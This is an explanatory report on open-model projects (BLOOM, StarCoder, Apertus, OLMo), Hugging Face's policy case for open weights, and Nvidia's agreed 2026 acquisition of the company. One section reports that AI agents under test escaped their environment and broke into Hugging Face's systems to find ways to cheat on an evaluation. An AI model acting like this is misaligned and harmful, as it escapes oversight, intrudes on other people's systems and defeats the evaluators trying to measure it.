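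BLOOM is a good test, because BigScience documented its methods about as thoroughly as anyone had. Suppose a university laboratory with eight A100s wanted to repeat the final training run at the same efficiency. The run took 1,082,990 GPU hours, so the laboratory would need

1,082,990 ÷ 8 ≈ 135,000 hours, or about 15 years

Repeating the whole project, including its failed trials and smaller models, would take 49 years. The laboratory would also lack much of the training text. Liesenfeld and colleagues call this gap between universities and the few companies that can train large models the "compute divide", and publishing how a model was trained does not narrow it.

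The computer used for a large model does not have to belong to a company. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, who are strong critics of the companies, write that the computing for large models is within reach of a handful of corporations "or government entities". BLOOM is evidence of this, since the French state supplied the computer and no technology company could veto the project.

This reply is convincing against the claim that only companies can train large models, but less so against the claim about control. GENCI granted BigScience a fixed amount of computing time for one project, and a group that wanted to try again would have had to persuade a public agency to choose it over other users. BigScience also relied on Hugging Face's staff, as its organisers admitted. Public computers give researchers a valuable second place to apply for computing time, but they still need approval to use it. How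 much this second option matters depends on whether governments keep buying machines large enough to train current models.

### The projects that followed

Le Scao and colleagues ended their paper with the hope that their account would help others to organise projects like BigScience. It soon did. Harm de Vries of ServiceNow, a business software company, took the idea of a similar project for programming models to Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, and the two companies announced BigCode in September 2022. They released StarCoder just over seven months later. Hughes, de Vries and colleagues (2023), in *The BigCode Project Governance Card*, give enough detail for a comparison:

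| | BLOOM | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 176 billion | 15.5 billion |
| Training tokens | 366 billion | 1 trillion |
| GPU hours for the main run | 1,082,990 | 320,256 |
| Computer | Jean Zay, public | Hugging Face's cluster |
| People who signed up | over 1,200 | 675 |
| Training data open to download | 223 of 498 parts | all 6.4 terabytes, on accepting the terms |

BigCode was a better project than BLOOM in several ways. It trained a small model, StarCoder, on plenty of text, using about 30% of BLOOM's GPU hours. StarCoder matched or beat the OpenAI programming model that BigCode had set out to equal. Programmers could check whether their code was in the collection and ask for its removal. The data were easier to share because BigCode kept to code whose licences allowed reuse, so an outsider with enough GPUs could come much closer to repeating StarCoder than BLOOM.

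BigCode was also much more of a company project. Employees of ServiceNow and Hugging Face led the steering committee, made up the core team and made the final decision when the community could not agree. Their work was equivalent to six full-time jobs, and Hughes and colleagues estimate that volunteers contributed at least as much time. Hugging Face also paid $39,000 for crowd workers to label data.

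Hugging Face seems to have rented even the cluster it used for StarCoder. Hughes and colleagues estimated the model's emissions using the electricity mix of an Amazon data-centre region in the western United States, which suggests that the cluster belonged to Amazon. If so, one of the most transparent language models of its time ran on hardware owned by one of the large companies that Widder and colleagues had in mind.

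Few projects have opened the early stages of model development to outsiders as BigScience did. Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open model projects, in start-ups, large companies, research institutes and volunteer groups. Collaboration was usually narrow and selective while a model was in training and broadened after its release, when outsiders could adapt and test it. The researchers name BigScience, EleutherAI and a newer project called Marin as exceptions that involved a community from the start. Governance ranged from central control by a company to loose grassroots organisation. Some of the interviewers had ties to their subject. One worked at Hugging Face, and another, Jennifer Ding, co-wrote the BigCode governance card.

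Later projects have also trained models on public computers. The Swiss AI Initiative trained Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters, on a Swiss public supercomputer. In August 2026 it ranked second in the European index, one place above BLOOMZ. OpenLLM-France trained Lucie, which has 7 billion parameters and ranked tenth, on Jean Zay, the same computer BigScience used for BLOOM. These two projects are the best support for the view that BLOOM was more than a one-off, although neither had a mass membership like BigScience's.

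Ai2's OLMo is the strongest case for a professional non-profit. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, gave OLMo 89 points, the highest score in its openness index, because Ai2 released the weights, data and code that others would need to replicate the model. Nvidia's Nemotron models scored 67, so a large company can be fairly open too.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse worried in 2024 that free weights from large companies were making projects like BLOOM rarer. Some smaller developers had stopped training their own models and were building on those of Meta or Mistral, whose training data they knew nothing about. Models like Apertus and OLMo have continued to appear, which shows that this fear was overstated, but companies have released many of the strongest open-weight models. Linåker and colleagues give high-performing examples from 2024 and 2025 that come from DeepSeek, Alibaba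 and Google. In the European Open Source AI Index of August 2026, DeepSeek V3.2, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma ranked far below BLOOMZ for openness.

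## Hugging Face's case for open science and its agreed sale to Nvidia, 2023 to 2026

Clément Delangue, a co-founder and the chief executive of Hugging Face, made the company's case for openness to the US House science committee on 22 June 2023, less than a year after BLOOM's release. In his opening statement, as reported by VentureBeat, he called open science and open-source AI "extremely aligned with the American values and interests". He explained his reasoning further in writing, and the company developed it in submissions to the US government in 2024 and 2025.

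### The arguments and the evidence

Delangue argued that a few rich organisations dominated AI and gave outsiders little or no access to their systems. In *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue*, Delangue (2023) pointed out that products like ChatGPT had grown out of open research, including the published design of the transformer. He wanted many people to find new uses for AI, rather than a few organisations making the most capable models stronger.

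In its advice on the White House's AI Action Plan, Hugging Face (2025) wrote that $4 billion invested in open systems could generate $8 trillion in value for the companies that use them. These figures come from research on ordinary open-source software, and Widder and colleagues dispute that the promises of open software carry over to AI. The company's practical reasons are more convincing. A bank that adapts an open model saves the cost of training one, can fit it to its own work and does not depend on a single supplier.

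Delangue also argued that outsiders must be able to inspect AI systems, because a closed system can hide illegal or harmful training data from researchers and auditors. He cited a Stanford University study that scored developers against the EU's draft AI Act. BigScience was the only developer he listed above 75%, while AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Anthropic scored below 25%. These scores are good evidence about BLOOM but weaker evidence about openness in general, because some of the draft's requirements were for disclosure, and a project that published its documentation was bound to do well on them.

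His example for safety was a watermark for AI-generated text, a hidden pattern that a program can detect. Researchers at the University of Maryland had developed one using Meta's OPT, whose weights they could get. The example shows that having a model's weights helps safety researchers, but a developer could give researchers the weights without releasing them to everyone.

Hugging Face accepts this distinction. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency, asked for comments on open-weight models. Hugging Face (2024) replied that the variety of people with access matters as well as their number, and that an organisation can achieve variety by "gating", or approving applicants one by one. One of its examples was the form researchers use to apply for access to ROOTS.

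Delangue's last argument was that more people should take part in AI, including people in other professions and speakers of other languages. His evidence was thin and mostly about his own platform, which encouraged groups to build datasets in their languages. He also asked Congress to support the National AI Research Resource, a programme that gives American researchers computing power. That request implies that free weights are not enough for broad participation. The company made the same point in 2024, when it wrote that people without the necessary computers or skills may be unable to use available weights.

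### What his colleagues emphasised

Hugging Face's researchers broadly shared these views but worked on different parts of the problem. Irene Solaiman, who worked on policy, has long argued that "open" and "closed" are two ends of a scale. The 2024 submission takes the same approach. A web page lets anyone try a model but not build on it. An interface for programmers lets the model's developer watch for misuse and block users, but also change the model during somebody's research. People who download the weights have full control, and the developer can no longer see what they do.

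Yacine Jernite, who had helped to organise BigScience, concentrated on data. In the 2025 submission, he, Solaiman and Avijit Ghosh warned that publishers were selling licences worth hundreds of millions of dollars to AI companies. They said that good data could soon cost at least as much as the computing for a leading model, and that small open developers would be unable to pay. They recommended tax incentives for organisations that contribute to public collections, along with standards for consent and anonymisation. These two aims can conflict, because asking for consent usually leaves less text to share, as BigScience had found with ROOTS.

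Sasha Luccioni, who led the study of BLOOM's carbon footprint, drew attention to energy use. The 2025 submission notes that running a popular model can eventually use more energy than training it, and recommends federal efficiency standards, citing the Energy Star label for appliances as a precedent. Margaret Mitchell, the company's chief ethics scientist, had earlier led the research that introduced model cards, short documents that describe a model's intended uses and limits. Delangue told Congress that the platform had more than 250,000 of them. Energy ratings and model cards would be just as useful for closed models, so neither is in itself a reason to publish weights.

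The company also adapted its argument to its audience. In 2023, Delangue had already spoken of American leadership, alongside democratic governance and the social effects of AI. By 2025, when the company was answering questions from the Trump administration, it devoted much more of its text to competitiveness and national security.

### From BLOOM to small models

In February 2023, Hugging Face and Amazon announced a partnership under which the next generation of BLOOM would run on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. No such model seems to have appeared. Hugging Face instead turned to models that people could run on their own machines.

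Hugging Face released the first SmolLM models in 2024, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. SmolLM3 followed in 2025 with 3 billion parameters and support for six languages. Its weights take up about 6 gigabytes, compared with BLOOM's 352, so it fits on an ordinary gaming graphics card and its users do not need a data centre or a network of volunteers. Hugging Face trained it on about 11 trillion tokens, or some 3,700 per parameter, compared with about two for BLOOM.

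Hugging Face could train in this way because it no longer lacked text. In 2024 it published FineWeb, a collection of about 15 trillion tokens of English web pages, more than 40 times the size of ROOTS. Anyone can download all of it, but Hugging Face built it by running automatic filters on Common Crawl, the method BigScience had wanted to move away from. A later version, FineWeb2, added more than 1,000 languages, also from Common Crawl.

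The company also published its methods. It released the training recipes and datasets for SmolVLM, a related family of models that can process images, and wrote the *Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training efficiently on many GPUs. In early 2025 it started Open-R1, an attempt to reconstruct the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose developer had released the weights but not the training data. The project's results included OlympicCoder, a small model for programming problems.

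Ghosh, Jernite and Solaiman began the summary of Hugging Face's *AI Policy @🤗: Response to the White House AI Action Plan RFI* (2025) with the advice not to "sleep on" open models. They reported that OlympicCoder wrote code better than Claude 3.7, Anthropic's latest model at the time, and that models with 2 billion parameters could do what had needed more than 100 billion two years earlier. The first comparison covers one specialised skill, though, and Claude was a general model. Small models let many more people run and adapt a language model, but they did not continue BigScience's attempt to match the largest models of the day.

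### Misuse and the July 2026 break-in

The main objection to open weights is that nobody can recall them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off if it turns out to be dangerous. After a public release, people can keep their copies, train away the safeguards and use the model unobserved. Delangue conceded to Congress that a fully open system "can attract malicious actors".

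In 2024 Hugging Face replied by asking how much more harm people can do with the weights than they already can by other means. It wrote that hostile states would probably build their own models, and that a propagandist may find human writers cheaper than a language model. Closed models can also do more damage than open ones, because a company that offers free access serves so many people. Models built specifically for harm, such as harassment, should be treated like malware, and Hugging Face's content policy allows it to take them down.

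The company also argued that a platform can respond after a release by adding warnings, restricting access or removing a model. These measures slow the model's spread but do not answer the objection, because removal does not affect copies people already have. Hugging Face admitted this limit for files that users pass directly to one another.

Most usefully, Hugging Face argued that open weights are riskier than a company's interface only if the attacker needs a kind of fine-tuning that the interface does not offer, harmful output is easy to recognise automatically, and the interface's safeguards withstand simple tricks. In 2024 users regularly got round safeguards, so a closed model often gave little protection. But this defence of open weights weakens as companies improve their safeguards. Hugging Face also observed that an open equivalent had followed every recent prominent closed model.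 If that continues, dangerous abilities will reach the public some time after the leading companies develop them.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, reports*, says Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

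Hugging Face first tried to use American companies' models to respond to the attack, but their safety features rejected the requests. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines and used it to contain the attack. According to The National CIO Review's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 Billion*, Delangue said the company had used Nvidia's version of a Chinese open model after proprietary ones failed.

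This became a strong argument for open weights, because a company under attack had needed a model that no outside supplier could restrict. But attackers can use the same model just as freely, and AI companies could also solve the defenders' problem by approving security teams in advance. The break-in also showed that models could now carry out attacks on their own, which makes the reassurances of 2024 look out of date.

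Later that month, Delangue and Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, signed an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026) counts 25 companies and organisations behind the letter, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM. Nvidia later put the number at more than 200. Huang promoted the letter in his first post on X (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*).

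### How Hugging Face makes money

Hugging Face charges customers for services such as running the platform's models on Nvidia GPUs. Nolan puts its revenue at roughly $150 million a year and reports that the company said it was close to making a profit. That revenue averages about $750 a year for each of the more than 200,000 companies that used the platform in 2026, so most of them probably paid little or nothing.

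Openness is therefore in Hugging Face's commercial interest. If developers stopped publishing weights, the company would have much less to host and fewer customers for its computing services. When it tells a government that restrictions on open weights would be harmful, it is also defending its main source of income. This does not make Delangue's arguments wrong, and Hugging Face spent its own money on BigScience and on models that it gave away.

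The people who make the models do not share in that income. Eric Hartford, who created the open-weight model Dolphin, complained to Forlini that the platform had never found a way for developers like him to earn money from their work (*Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji*, 2026).

### The agreement with Nvidia

Nvidia had been an investor since 2023, when a funding round valued Hugging Face at $4.5 billion. In 2025, according to a Financial Times report that Forlini cites, Hugging Face turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia at a valuation of $7 billion. The deal would have made Nvidia the largest minority shareholder, and the founders wanted the platform to stay independent. Delangue has not confirmed the offer and has said that reports about the company's fundraising can be "quite far from reality".

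A year later he agreed to sell the whole company for $12,930,300,000. The two sides signed the deal on 2 September 2026 and announced it the next day. The price looks like a joke about the hugging-face emoji, which is number 129,303 in Unicode, the standard list of characters. About $11.9 billion is cash for the shareholders, and up to $1 billion is Nvidia shares to persuade employees to stay. Stanciuc (2026) calculated in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* that the price was about 86 times yearly revenue, so Nvidia was clearly not buying the company for its existing hosting business.

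Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, wrote that Delangue "came to me as he considered the next chapter" for the company. Delangue also said, in an interview reported in TIKR's *Nvidia Agrees to Acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 Billion*, that his team had approached Nvidia over the summer because open-source AI was at "a turning point" and needed more resources, scale and visibility. He told reporters that "the planets aligned" and that he wanted to grow from 18 million users to 100 million within a few years. These statements do not explain why the founders no longer needed the independence they had reportedly protected in 2025.

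HotHardware's *It's Official* quotes Delangue's earlier warning that "concentration of power is the biggest risk in AI". When reporters asked about competition law, he replied that power already lay with the companies that sell access to closed models, and that Nvidia's support for open ones would spread it more widely. He called the deal "a much needed thing in the world", according to Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*.

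Nvidia already dominates the market for the chips that run AI models, even if Delangue is right about the models themselves. The investor Jed Ellerbroek estimated in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) that seven customers, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, provided about 70% of Nvidia's revenue. Some of them are developing their own chips. Cheap open models would give Nvidia many smaller customers. They would also push down the price of AI models, leaving more of the profit for the company that makes the chips. The sale could therefore strengthen Nvidia while weakening the leading model developers.

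### The promises of neutrality

Nvidia promised that Hugging Face would remain open to everyone. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks the promises, found three of them in Nvidia's filing to the US financial regulator: the platform will stay open, people will be able to upload and download the models they choose, and Hugging Face will keep supporting other companies' chips. A fourth promise, that nobody will have to use Nvidia's computing, is not in the filing. Inside the Suits attributes it to Huang's personal account, but he also made it on Nvidia's official blog.

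Nvidia also has a business reason to keep its word. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice-president, told reporters that developers would come to the platform only if they trusted it and could run their models anywhere.

Hartford worried that Nvidia could favour its own chips without breaking any of these promises. Most developers rely on Hugging Face's Transformers library to run new models. If its engineers make each model work well on Nvidia's chips first and on rival chips months later, most people will use Nvidia even though they don't have to. Hartford expected this to happen through "the dynamics of ownership", not a conspiracy. He thought Hugging Face already leaned towards Nvidia because so many people used Nvidia's chips.

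Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Axios that Nvidia would also see which models and datasets were becoming popular weeks before the technology press reported it. Nvidia could use this in its own business, since it has published more than 500 models on the platform. It also has stakes in other developers whose models compete for users, and Fortune (2026) reports that it had invested nearly $50 billion in AI laboratories.

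An earlier Nvidia acquisition gives some reason to doubt the company's promises about openness. Open Source For You's *Caffe Creator Quits NVIDIA Over Open Source Dispute* cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis about LeptonAI, a start-up that Nvidia bought in April 2025. Nvidia reportedly pledged to publish the code of LeptonAI's main platform by 2026 but then dropped the plan, and Yangqing Jia, a prominent AI developer, left the company afterwards. If the report is accurate, the case is a close precedent, though breaking a promise about Hugging Face would anger far more people.

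### The inquiry and Huang's resignation

The US Justice Department was examining the purchase by October 2026, according to a Reuters report of 28 October that was based on two unnamed sources and relayed by Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Officials were asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether Nvidia could use the platform to harm its rivals. The department had already been investigating Nvidia more broadly for years. Both the department and Nvidia declined to comment on the report.

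The US government could also affect the deal by restricting open models. Many of the models on Hugging Face come from China, and The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* notes that Nvidia warned investors about possible restrictions on them. Nvidia will therefore have even more reason to lobby for open weights if it completes the purchase.

Huang, who had made the promises, resigned from Nvidia on 11 November. Delangue called it a very sad day and wrote that Hugging Face would fight for open-source AI harder than ever. In *Open-source AI without Jensen*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who writes a newsletter on open models, called the resignation a major setback for open models in the United States. He thought Nvidia still had a financial interest in supporting them, but that the generous funding had been Huang's personal bet and would very likely end.

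Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, told analysts on 17 November that the company still intended to expand Hugging Face and make AI more open. According to IT168's *英伟达最新表态：黄仁勋辞职后，开源AI的策略不变* (2026), the acquisition did not come up directly in the questions that followed. Nvidia expected to complete it in the first half of 2027, if regulators approved.
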